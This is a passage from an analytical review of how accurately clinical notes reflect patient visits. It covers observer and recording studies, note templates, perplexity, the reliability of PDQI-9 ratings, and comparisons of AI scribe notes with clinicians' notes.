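Berdahl and colleagues followed nine residents through 180 patient visits in two emergency departments. Trained observers, most of them undergraduates, used a checklist to record each part of the physical examination as it happened. Audio recorders captured the questions about symptoms. The residents thought the study was about how they spent their time. Three more residents withdrew over privacy concerns after learning its real purpose, so the remaining group is small and possibly unrepresentative.

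For the review of systems, the notes documented a median of 14 body systems, while the recordings supported a median of 5. Overall, the researchers could confirm 38.5% of the documented systems from the recordings. That figure depends heavily on a stock statement that all other systems were negative. It appeared in the notes for 97 of the 177 visits in this part of the analysis, and the researchers counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored it, they could confirm 54.2% of the systems the notes listed directly. Doctors who used the statement had discussed about as many systems (a median of 5) as those who listed everything directly (a median of 4).

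For the physical examination, the researchers first set aside text that an observer could not verify. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted as verifiable because it implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not, since a doctor could notice that from the doorway. About 16% of the documented body systems had only unverifiable text. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the rest.

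The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts unrelated to the patient's complaint. This table gives the number of documented examinations that no observer saw:

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose and throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
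| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Observers failed to confirm 7 of 101 documented examinations (7%) that matched the patient's complaint, and 75 of 155 (48%) that did not. We would expect this difference if doctors examined the part that hurt and let a template fill in the rest, although the study could not measure the effect of templates. The difference also suggests that much of the unsupported text was padding. That text could still matter if a patient with chest pain later developed abdominal pain, since observers failed to confirm a third of the abdominal or genitourinary examinations documented for patients with chest pain.

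The true confirmation rate could be somewhat higher than 53.2%. Observers without medical training can miss a quick maneuver, and they were not present for every contact with the patient. Supervising doctors also signed the notes and may have examined some patients themselves. But the researchers gave the residents the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could belong to several body systems. I don't expect these problems to explain why the observers did not see 82% of the ear, nose and throat examinations in patients with abdominal complaints.

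Human scribes made little apparent difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of the examination systems in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one. Only one of the two hospitals had scribes, so the comparison is weak.

### Hidden recorders and silent examinations

Doctors may behave differently when they know they are being watched, so for *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors with hidden audio recorders to see 36 physicians unannounced. The actors, known as standardized patients, each played one of four cases and made 105 visits in total. The Veterans Affairs study gives the totals as 455 findings missing from the notes and 181 documented falsely. That is about four omissions and two false entries per visit, so a test that looked only for false statements would have missed most of the errors.

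Audio is good evidence about conversation. If the doctor never asks about chest pain and the patient never mentions it, the recording will show that. Examinations are harder to verify because doctors often do them in silence. A recorder might pick up "take a deep breath" but not a look at a rash. An auditor with only audio should therefore call an unconfirmed examination unverified rather than false.

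Video would help only if the reviewers used the images. The Veterans Affairs reviewers worked from transcripts. *Lost in transcription*, a study of 135 recorded surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, also transcribed its footage to compare it with the case notes.

Notes have long differed from what happened at the visit. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 review, includes a study that compared medical records with audio recordings. The records contained only 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol counseling that doctors gave. They almost never listed such advice when the doctor had not given it, possibly because no default text filled it in. But in another study in the review, which used standardized patients, the records listed 36% of the necessary actions that doctors had failed to perform. Templates make false entries easy, but they are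 probably not the only cause.

### The case for templates

A template can also remind a doctor of something they would otherwise forget. An empty field for the discharge plan does this much better than a field that already reads "abdomen normal", so the best argument for templates supports those that leave most of the writing to the doctor.

Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, tested a note template at four US teaching hospitals. The template imported little text automatically. For instance, it prompted the doctor to name the pertinent laboratory results instead of inserting them all. It ended with a checklist of items such as urinary catheters and discharge planning. Interns (doctors in their first year of training) attended a lecture on documentation problems and could choose whether to use the template.

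The researchers compared 200 notes from before the change with 199 from after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (lines, at three hospitals) | 361 | 265 |
| Only relevant test results, with older ones removed | 29% | 63% |
| Discharge plan, goals or expected length of stay | 47% | 78% |
| Concise but adequately complete | 61% | 81% |
| PDQI-9 thoroughness | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| PDQI-9 accuracy | 3.8 | 4.1 |

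The notes became shorter but seemed more complete, which suggests that much of the omitted text had been useless. Interns also signed their notes more than an hour earlier in the day.

The evidence that the notes got shorter is stronger than the evidence that they got better. The graders were unblinded teaching faculty involved in the study, and they often disagreed with each other. The interns also had several more months of experience by the second round. At the University of Iowa, 79% of the later notes used the template, but no PDQI-9 item improved. Graders could consult the rest of the chart, but nobody compared the notes with the visits, so a well-written account of an examination that never took place could still have earned a 5 for accuracy.

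*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes a note template that imports very little clinical data. Links open the patient's data in a panel beside the note, and the template includes prompts for the doctor to write what the data mean. The links disappear when the doctor publishes the note. If the doctor writes nothing under a heading, the reader can at least see that the section is empty.

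Templates have had mixed results elsewhere. *Exploring the Impact of Standardized, Condition-Specific Note Templates on Quality Metrics* cites research in which they improved surgeons' operative notes but only slightly improved documentation of why a patient needed a scan.

A template's prompts can't supply the reasoning. Habboush, Hoyt and Beidas (2018), in *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool*, give the example of a patient who comes in with a headache and, during the review of systems, mentions losing weight without trying. A resident could enter both facts in the correct fields and never connect them. The note would be complete by the template's standards, but the next doctor would have to notice the combination themselves.

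### Predictable wording as a warning sign

Recording visits is expensive and intrusive, so a test that needs only the note would be useful. Such a test could measure how predictable the wording is. Zhang and colleagues used a word-pair model to look for text that was surprising given one patient's earlier notes. A language model trained on many patients' notes can instead estimate how surprising a sentence would be in any patient's chart.

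The usual measure is perplexity. The model reads the text in order and gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | earlier words)

Perplexity = 2ᴴ

Here N is the number of words and H is the average surprise per word, in bits. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the four words after "lungs" in "lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally". Then H is 1 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words each time. If it assigns a probability of 1/8 to each of the four words after "lungs" in "lungs crackle at left base", H is 3 and the perplexity is 8.

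In *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021), Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early LLM, on notes from US intensive care units and, separately, on records of stroke patients at a London hospital. On new text from the same collections, perplexity was 3.15 for the US notes and 9.58 for the London records, compared with 35.56 for the original GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. Measured in bits, the Wikipedia articles carried roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much information per word or word fragment as the clinical text.

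Some of that gap probably arises because each clinical model had trained on notes from the collection it was tested on, while the original GPT-2 had no extra training on Wikipedia. The London model's perplexity was about 23 to 24 on the US notes, but the models trained on US notes scored between 94 and 120 on the London notes, far above the original GPT-2's 35.56 on Wikipedia. A model trained at one hospital may be poor at predicting another's stock phrases, so an auditor would probably need a model trained on local notes.

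Searle and colleagues warn that the measure does not capture how informative a text is to a human reader, since a repeated finding may confirm that a condition is continuing. They also measured whole collections and did not test whether perplexity could pick out templated or unsupported sentences. In the invented example, "lungs clear" has a perplexity of 2 whether or not the doctor listened to the lungs, while a fabricated crackle would look informative. Yet if the patient is short of breath, clear lungs may be one of the most useful findings in the note.

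Perplexity may be an even weaker signal for AI-drafted notes. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so even a note full of accurate detail could be written in predictable phrases. An auditor who has recordings but not enough time to listen to them all might still use perplexity to find stock sentences to check first.

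## PDQI-9: what the rating scale asks and how well raters agree

Perplexity and duplication scores need no human reader, but the more usual way to assess a clinical note is to have clinicians rate it, often on the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Two of its nine items, accuracy and thoroughness, should lower the score of a fluent but empty note. Because they make up less than a quarter of the total, such a note can still score well overall. Raters also often disagree about the same note.

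### The nine items

The scale began in 2008 as a list of 22 items. In *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012) cut the list to nine. They tested the shorter version on nine hospital notes: three admission notes, three progress notes and three discharge summaries. The raters were seven program directors or assistant directors and 24 attending physicians or chief residents.

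Raters score each item from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45. The instructions on the form are to review the patient's chart before rating the note. Some items depend on that step much more than others:

| Item | Description of an ideal note | What a rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Contains the latest test results and recommendations | The source |
| Accurate | True, with no incorrect information | The source |
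| Thorough | Complete, with every issue of importance to the patient | The source |
| Useful | Extremely relevant, with valuable information or analysis | The note and some knowledge of the case |
| Synthesized | Reflects the author's understanding of the patient and ability to plan care | The note and some knowledge of the case |
| Organized | Structured so that the reader can follow the patient's course | The note alone |
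| Comprehensible | Clear, with nothing ambiguous or hard to understand | The note alone |
| Succinct | Brief, to the point and without redundancy | The note alone |
| Internally consistent | No part ignores or contradicts another | The note alone |

The last four items are worth up to 20 of the 45 points, and a well-written but empty note can get all 20. "Useful" and "synthesized" are harder to classify, because a clinician can see whether a note contains reasoning but must know the case to tell whether it is the reasoning the patient needed.

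A rater with only the note can still catch some omissions. If the plan includes an antibiotic but the note never mentions an infection, something is probably missing. But the rater can't tell that a symptom was left out if nothing else in the note points to it.

Researchers often drop the items that their raters can't judge, as the Veterans Affairs reviewers did. Van Buchem, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, had students listen to a recording of each visit before rating the notes. The researchers removed "up-to-date" and "synthesized" because the students could not have judged them. *Natural Language Processing–Enabled and Conventional Data Capture Methods* describes a test that also omitted "up-to-date", in which expert clinicians compared each note with a reference version.

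These choices were sensible, but they change what the total score measures. With all nine items, the four that a rater can score from the note alone make up 44% of the maximum. Dropping two of the other five raises that share to 57%.

### Versions for AI notes

The original scale has no item for hallucinations, so researchers who study AI notes often add one. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* (Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues, 2026) used a ten-item version that leaves out "up-to-date" and adds "free from hallucination" and "free from bias". The maximum score is 50.

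Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, kept the scale at nine items but replaced "up-to-date" with "free from hallucination" and "synthesized" with an item on translation into English. They use examples to distinguish hallucination from inaccuracy: a note is inaccurate if it mentions abdominal pain when the patient described chest pain, and it contains a hallucination if it describes the patient as a smoker when nobody discussed smoking. Raters could reasonably mark the second note down for accuracy as well, so one mistake may lower the scores on two items.

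An omission still counts mainly against "thorough". The new items can even raise an empty note's score, since a note with little content has little that could be fabricated. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally validated their new items, so the original scale's reliability figures may not apply to the adapted version.

### An empty note that scores 36

In this invented example, a man comes in for a blood pressure check and mentions that he has fainted twice this month. His doctor suspects the tablets. The note reads: "Seen for blood pressure review. Reading today 128/76. Medication discussed. Follow-up in three months." All four sentences are true, but the next doctor to read them would not learn about the fainting.

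Suppose a rater gives this note a 2 on each of "thorough", "useful" and "synthesized" and a 5 on each of the other six items. The total is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36.

Bracken, Reilly and colleagues (2025) quote scores of about 36.6 for good notes and 26.2 for bad ones in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of AI documentation systems. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) cite the same figures in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, with the labels "good or excellent" and "terrible or bad". The empty note scores almost the same as a good note. Even if the rater gave it the lowest possible score on all three weak items, its total would be 33, which is closer to 36.6 than to 26.2.

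The total can hide false statements in the same way. Gupta's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* gives the example of an incorrect dose in a note that is otherwise well organized and consistent. If the rater noticed the error and gave the note a 2 for accuracy and a 5 for everything else, the total would be 42 out of 45.

A hospital could require minimum scores for "accurate" and "thorough" as well as for the total. This would catch the blood pressure note if raters could score those two items reliably.

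### How well raters agree

Researchers often report agreement as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In one common form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the notes:

ICC = Vₙ ÷ (Vₙ + Vᵣ + Vₑ)

Here Vₙ is the variation between notes, Vᵣ is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others, and Vₑ is the remaining variation. If raters always gave the same note the same score, the ICC would be 1. Stetson and colleagues reported good agreement, with an ICC of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.72 to 0.91).

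An ICC can describe either one rater's scores or the average of a panel's. Averaging over seven raters divides Vᵣ and Vₑ by seven, so the panel's ICC is higher. If a single rater's scores have an ICC of 0.40, the average of seven has an ICC of 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60/7), or 0.82. The single-rater ICC applies to a hospital that assigns one reviewer to each note.

Raters agreed much less in a 2017 study at a private hospital in Melbourne, which Suki's *Clinical Documentation in the Age of Ambient AI* (2026) cites as evidence against the scale. The researchers selected 220 emergency department notes, half of them written with the help of human scribes. An emergency physician and either a senior resident or a senior nurse independently rated each note. Among the 217 notes with two ratings, the correlation between the two totals was 0.07, so one rater's score barely helped predict the other's. One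 note got 18 from one rater and 41 from the other.

All nine raters then scored the same four notes, which the researchers had picked as examples of good and poor quality. The scores did not differ significantly between the notes.

Some raters were much stricter than others, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The raters had no training in the scale, saw only the one consultation and spent two to four minutes on each note. When the scale was first developed, raters had the patient's whole history and took seven to ten minutes. One of the Melbourne raters gave every note a 4 for accuracy, pointing out that nobody could assess it without having been at the consultation.

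Simpler questions did not improve agreement much. The two raters agreed 55% of the time on whether a note omitted anything, but chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, given how often they answered yes. They agreed 88% of the time on whether they could manage the patient using only the note, but they answered yes for more than 90% of notes, so chance would produce about 86%. The scale's wording may therefore matter less than the raters having nothing to compare the notes with.

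Although the raters disagreed, each rater's nine scores for a note tended to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.93 in Melbourne and 0.87 to 0.94 in the original study. Alongside a correlation of 0.07 between raters, the high alpha looks more like a halo effect than the strength researchers usually consider it. In a halo effect, a rater forms a general impression of the note and scores every item to match. If that is happening here, a fluent note may get a higher score for thoroughness partly because it reads well.

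The original validation can't rule this out, because Stetson and colleagues correlated the totals with the raters' general impressions of the notes, and a halo effect would raise that correlation. The correlations for individual notes ranged from −0.678 to 0.856. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, raters who gave higher totals on at least one note tended to have a lower general impression of it. None of the study's main measures tested whether the total falls when an important fact is missing.

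Agreement can also look better than it is when nearly every note gets a high score. Khan and colleagues, some of whom work at Sahl AI, studied the company's scribe. Two physicians listened to the recording of each visit before rating the note. Their scores were within one point of each other on 96% to 100% of notes, but the ICCs ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. Both results are possible if almost all the scores are 4s and 5s, because the physicians' scores would then be close even if they disagreed about which notes deserved the 4s. They also reviewed and reconciled any scores that were two or more points apart, which may have raised the percentage within one point.

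### Suki's white paper

Suki, which sells an AI scribe, argues in its white paper *The broken ruler* (2026) that the PDQI-9 is unsuitable for AI notes. In the test behind this argument, trained physicians rated 84 paired notes written by two candidate versions of Suki's model: 23 from internal medicine, 21 from orthopedic surgery, 20 from oncology and 20 from pediatrics. Suki reports that two reviewers of the same note agreed no more often than if they had flipped a coin, and that they did not agree at all on made-up or incorrect facts.

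Gupta, a Suki engineer who worked on the test, adds that accuracy ratings were unreliable and that raters' consistency depended on which model wrote the note. A data-formatting bug at first hid the worst disagreement.

The coin comparison is hard to interpret. Two raters choosing at random from five scores would match one time in five, so matching half the time could be well above chance. But if nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s, raters would match about half the time by chance. The finding on hallucinations also applies less to the original scale, which has no hallucination item, than to the adapted versions.

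Suki has a commercial interest in the result. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that the company is exploring its own new rubric and plans to release a larger study. In *Setting a New Standard for AI-Generated Clinical Notes* (2025), Suki called an updated PDQI-9 "clinically validated" and used it to evaluate its own notes, but a year later it called the scale's utility "suspect". Suki may have changed its view because of what its test showed, but the Melbourne study is better evidence of poor agreement because it did not come from a scribe vendor and gives its figures in more detail.

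### The case for the scale

Much of this criticism faults the PDQI-9 for failing at a task it was not designed for. Stetson and colleagues wanted to measure overall quality. They said separate tools were needed to detect redundancy, and they called for trials at other hospitals and in other specialties. A general scale is useful because a hospital can apply the same nine items to an admission note and a clinic note. According to *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, researchers have also used the PDQI-9 for discharge summaries, although its developers did not design it specifically for the handover from hospital to outpatient care.

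PDQI-9 scores can also reflect omissions when the rater knows what is missing. Kernberg and colleagues listed the facts that notes on 14 simulated visits should contain, then had ChatGPT-4 write three notes for each visit. They found an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. A team member gave the notes an average score of 29.7, closer to the "bad" figure than to the "good" one. The study used only one rater, who probably knew about the errors, and the model is now old, but the result suggests that giving raters the source affects their scores.

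The evidence on whether training improves agreement is mixed. The Melbourne raters had no training and agreed poorly, but Suki reports that its trained reviewers did little better. Training might help raters agree on what "thorough" means, but they can't learn from it what the patient said.

### Scoring each part of the note

In *QNOTE*, Burke, Hoang and colleagues developed a scale on which raters separately score each part of an outpatient note, such as the history or the plan. Fierce Healthcare's *New tool effective in evaluating quality of clinical notes* reports that 16 primary care doctors tested the scale on 300 notes about patients with type 2 diabetes, and that the researchers preferred it to a single grade for the whole note.

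Burke, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing audiovisual visit and in-person visit note quality*, used four parts of the scale to compare 100 notes from video visits with 100 from in-person visits. Seven physicians rated each part as acceptable (100 points), partially acceptable (50) or unacceptable (0). They had no training in the scale, yet the ICC was 0.81. The biggest difference was in the history of the patient's present illness:

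| History of present illness | Video visits | In-person visits |
|---|---|---|
| Average QNOTE score | 63.7 | 82.5 |
| Average length (words) | 171 | 134 |
| Words in sentences with clinical information | 77 | 116 |

The histories from video visits were longer but contained less clinical information. Much of the extra text was boilerplate, such as statements that the visit had taken place by video. The raters gave these histories lower scores, so they probably did not mistake padding for content.

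Scoring the parts separately also shows an auditor where a note is weak, which a PDQI-9 total does not. An auditor who looks only at the average loses that information. A note with three acceptable parts and an unacceptable history would score 75, about the same as the video notes' overall average of 75.8.

QNOTE does not solve the problem of the missing source. The physicians received each note in its own document, with nothing to compare it with. They could see that a history was thin, but they would have had no reason to mark down a detailed history that left out the fainting.

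UC Davis Health avoided this problem by surveying the physicians who had conducted the visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes the survey, in which physicians reported whether each AI draft contained omissions, hallucinations, bias, or material included by mistake, and how serious any error was. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to complete. Physicians reported omissions in 64 of 356 drafts (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). They may have forgotten some details, but they usually completed the survey on the day of the visit.

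Combining the answers into one score could again hide serious errors. Each draft started with four points, one for each type of error, and lost 0.2 points for each step on a severity scale from 0 to 5. A draft whose only error was an omission of the highest severity would still score 3 out of 4. Nineteen drafts contained an error that the physicians thought posed a serious risk, but only 11 scored below 3.

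### PDSQI-9 for summaries of records

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, adapts the PDQI-9 to summaries that an LLM writes from a patient's notes. It keeps seven of the original items and replaces "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with one item on whether the summary cites its sources and another on stigmatizing language.

In the validation study, seven physicians trained in the scale evaluated 779 summaries and answered 8,329 questions. That is about 11 answers per summary, so the 779 probably counts each physician's reading of the same summary separately. The overall ICC was 0.867, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.879. A statistical analysis sorted the items into four groups (organization, clarity, accuracy and utility), which together explained 58% of the variation in scores. Longer notes were associated with slightly lower scores for succinctness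 (ρ = −0.20) and organization (ρ = −0.19).

The results for individual items are less impressive. They include Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Item | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.66 |
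| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Organized | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Synthesized | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The two columns probably differ so much because the ICCs measure the reliability of the whole panel's average score, while Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely individual raters' scores match. For all but one of these items, the ICC is identical to the item's reported Cronbach's alpha, as it would be if the researchers had calculated it for the panel's average. A hospital with seven trained physicians to rate each summary could have some confidence in their average score for thoroughness, but with only one physician per summary, it should expect reliability closer to 0.42.

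Raters agreed most on citations and succinctness, which they can judge largely from the summary alone. They agreed much less on accuracy and thoroughness, the two items that matter most for detecting an empty summary. The PDSQI-9 is still a better choice than the PDQI-9 for chart summaries, because its developers tested it on such summaries and used far more text.

### Language models as raters

Having seven physicians rate notes is expensive, so some researchers have LLMs apply the scale instead. Gładysz and colleagues did this at a hospital in Aarau, Switzerland. Two surgeons saw 12 simulated patients with common hand disorders, and each visit produced four notes: one dictated to a secretary, one dictated with speech recognition software, and two drafted by an LLM, one from the surgeon's dictation and the other from a recording of the visit. Claude 3, GPT-4 and o1-preview then rated all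 48 notes on the ten-item scale.

The models scored the notes without transcripts of the visits. For eight of the ten items, including accuracy and thoroughness, they had only the note. For hallucination and bias, they compared the note with the speech recognition note for the same patient, which automatically got a 5 on both items. If the surgeon had missed a mistake in the speech recognition note, a more accurate note could have lost points for contradicting it.

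The average score was 46.7 out of 50. Accuracy averaged 5.0 for three of the four kinds of note and 4.7 for the other. As Gładysz and colleagues acknowledge, a model that can't check a note against the visit is rating how plausible the note seems. LLMs are good at writing plausible notes, so high scores for LLM-drafted notes are unsurprising.

The models also ranked the notes differently. GPT-4 gave both kinds of AI-drafted note 44 and both kinds of dictated note 46, while o1-preview gave the AI-drafted notes a perfect 50. Krippendorff's alpha for the total scores was −0.433, meaning the models' scores disagreed 43% more than chance would predict. The prompt had different rules for different kinds of note, so it presumably revealed how each note had been produced, which may have influenced the scores.

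The three models date from 2024, and newer ones might agree with each other more often. A better model given only the blood pressure note might flag it as thin, but it could not detect that the note left out the patient's fainting. Whether LLM judges can find omissions when they have the transcript is a separate question.

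## AI and human notes rated with PDQI-9

Two blinded studies used adapted versions of the PDQI-9 to compare AI notes with notes that clinicians wrote from the same recordings. The human notes scored much higher in one study, but in the other the scores were almost equal and raters preferred the AI notes slightly more often. A single noisy recording accounts for more than half of the gap in the first study. The studies also differed in their products, human writers, raters and sponsors, and it is hard to say how much each difference mattered.

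### Five simulated visits

Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the first study, *Rapid evaluation of artificial intelligence technology used for ambient dictation in primary care*, in April 2026. Melillo (2026), who reported on Reddy's conference talk about it, writes that the researchers recorded a real clinician seeing trained actors. Eleven AI scribes and three clinicians then wrote a note on each of five visits. According to NEJM Clinician, six raters scored each note. They used the ten-item version of the scale, which has totals from 10 to 50.

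*Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the average scores:

| Visit | Recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | No reported problem | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
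| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The gaps in the two visits with accents were not statistically significant, but each visit had only three human notes, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of three points.

If each visit counts equally, the AI notes scored 8.6 points lower on average than the human notes, and the back pain visit alone accounts for 4.7 of those points. The human notes had their highest average score of the five visits on that one, so the speech must have been intelligible. The AI scribes probably lost much of it during speech recognition, before an LLM drafted the note.

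The AI notes on back pain can't have looked very good. Even if they got the minimum of 1 on six items, their total of 20.3 leaves only 14.3 points for "organized", "comprehensible", "succinct" and "internally consistent", an average of about 3.6 each. The study's most striking result is therefore mainly about visibly bad notes, which are easier to catch than fluent but empty ones.

The average may also hide large differences between products. Seven failed notes with the minimum score of 10 and four decent ones with 38 would average 20.2, almost exactly the reported figure. A hospital would want to know whether every scribe writes poor notes in noise or only some do, but Federal Practitioner reports that contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting individual vendors' results.

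### What the study found where the audio was clear

The human notes scored higher when the audio was clear. In the heart failure visit, the only one without a reported audio problem, they scored 5.6 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Melillo describes the noise and the masks as occurring in the same visit, which would mean that the chest pain visit was also recorded clearly. The human notes scored 7.4 points higher there.

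One or two visits is little evidence, though, and the heart failure visit may have been unusually difficult to write up. The human notes also got their lowest average for that visit. It was a follow-up, and follow-up notes often depend on what is already in the chart.

The scores for individual items also help separate the effect of noise. HealthDay (2026) reports that across all five visits, the AI notes had their largest deficits in thoroughness (−1.23 points out of 5), organization (−1.06) and usefulness (−1.03). The largest possible gap on one item is 4 points, so the noisy back pain visit could have contributed at most 0.8 points (4 ÷ 5) to the thoroughness deficit. The remaining 0.43 points must come from the other four visits, where the gap averaged at least 0.54. This assumes that the pooled figure weights each visit equally, but it suggests that the AI notes were less thorough even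 without the noise.

### A near tie in a vendor's study

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, tested the scribe made by Suki, the company that later argued against using the PDQI-9 for AI notes. They used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. In each specialty, one physician who had not been at the visits wrote a note for each visit from the recording and transcript. Two raters from the same specialty then scored the physician's note and the scribe's note without knowing who or what had written them.

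| Item | Physicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Useful | 4.03 | 4.05 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Average of all ten items | 4.25 | 4.20 |

On a 50-point scale, the averages would be about 42.5 for the physicians and 42 for the AI. The human notes in Reddy's study averaged 41.2, so the two studies differed mainly in their AI scores. They did not use identical items. Palm and colleagues asked about hallucinations in a separate yes-or-no question, which did not affect the average. Raters reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

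Leaving hallucinations out of the average helped the AI notes only a little. If the average had included an extra item, scored 1 for notes with a hallucination and 5 for all others, the gap between the AI and human notes would have grown from 0.05 to about 0.09.

### Why the results differ

Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone can explain why published audits of AI notes disagree. These two studies differed in nearly every part of their method.

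Palm and colleagues excluded recordings with audio too poor to transcribe, while Reddy's team deliberately included difficult ones. Without the back pain visit, the average gap in Reddy's study falls from 8.6 points to 4.9, still about ten times the gap in Palm's study. Palm and colleagues also kept only visits in which nobody said anything that could identify the patient, which may not be typical.

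Reddy's result is an average over 11 scribes, and Palm's is for one. Reddy's scribes may also have been older. Federal Practitioner describes the study as part of a "technology sprint" sponsored by the Veterans Health Administration, and Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024) describes a Veterans Affairs competition for such tools that ran from January to May 2024. If this was the same event, Reddy's AI notes probably date from early 2024, several months before Palm's, which are from October 2024. Palm and colleagues considered their own results somewhat outdated when they published them, so neither study is a good guide to the scribes on sale now.

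Reddy's study had 18 human writers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). At three notes per visit, each writer probably wrote about one. Palm's physicians each wrote 17 to 20. Someone who writes a single note for a study may take more care to include everything, which could help explain why the human notes were more thorough than the AI notes in Reddy's study and less thorough in Palm's.

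One person's writing could also shift Palm's results considerably. In an earlier version of the paper, Palm and colleagues report that the notes one person wrote for obstetrics and gynecology averaged 4.75 out of 5. They could not tell whether the AI notes compared badly in that specialty because the visits were harder for the AI scribe or because that person wrote unusually well.

The human notes in both studies came from people who had no patient in front of them. Clinicians writing up their own visits have done worse against AI. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), two Australian general practitioners saw four simulated patients and wrote their own notes. Their notes averaged 38 out of 50, and those of four commercial AI scribes averaged between 40 and 45. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe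 technology*, clinicians' routine notes averaged 34.6 out of 40 and AI notes on the same appointments averaged 37.1.

Both comparisons are small, with four visits and 18 pairs of notes, and the overall difference in Foo's study was not statistically significant. But a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scribe should care more about how the scribe's notes compare with those its own clinicians have time to write than with notes written for a study.

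Palm's raters had the recording and transcript, so they could check for omissions. News coverage of Reddy's study does not mention whether its raters had them too. That study had 30 raters, with six for each note, which suggests that each rater read all 14 notes on one visit. Comparing those notes may have partly substituted for a recording and transcript, because someone who has read the same diagnosis in 13 notes will probably notice if it is missing from the fourteenth. Palm's raters saw only two notes per visit, so they relied more on the recording.

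Palm and colleagues report high agreement between raters in three specialties, but their measure is easy to satisfy. For a five-point item it is:

r = 1 − s² ÷ 2

Here s² is the variance of the raters' scores for one note, and 2 is the variance expected if they chose scores at random. Scores of 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.5, so r is 0.75, which counts as high. If one rater gives the AI note a 5 and the physician's note a 4, and the other does the reverse, agreement is high for both notes even though the raters disagree about which is better.

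The Veterans Health Administration, which runs clinics and might buy a scribe, funded Reddy's study. Four of Palm's five authors list Suki as an affiliation, and the recordings came from Suki's database. Vendors can influence a result without falsifying anything, for example by choosing which product version and visits to test. Still, Palm and colleagues published the higher hallucination rate and a slightly lower overall score for their own product. Foo's study, in which AI did best, had no funding, but two of its authors advise the scribe company Lyrebird Health.

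Noise is the only one of these factors whose effect can be estimated from the published scores. To separate the effects of the others, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time, for instance by having the same raters score a scribe's note, the treating clinician's note and an outside writer's note for each visit.

### When doctors infer what nobody said

Raters found hallucinations in a fifth of the physicians' notes. Foo and colleagues also found some in human notes. In one note, the doctor recorded a high body mass index when only the patient's weight had come up. Another listed a liver function test, although the doctor had only mentioned blood tests.

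Foo's raters counted these as hallucinations because the transcript did not support them. But the doctor who ordered the liver test knew which test they meant, and a note that names it is more useful than one that says "blood tests". Palm's physicians had not been at the visits, so any unsupported details in their notes were guesses or mistakes. A count of notes with hallucinations therefore doesn't separate useful clarifications from false statements.

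### Succinct but not thorough

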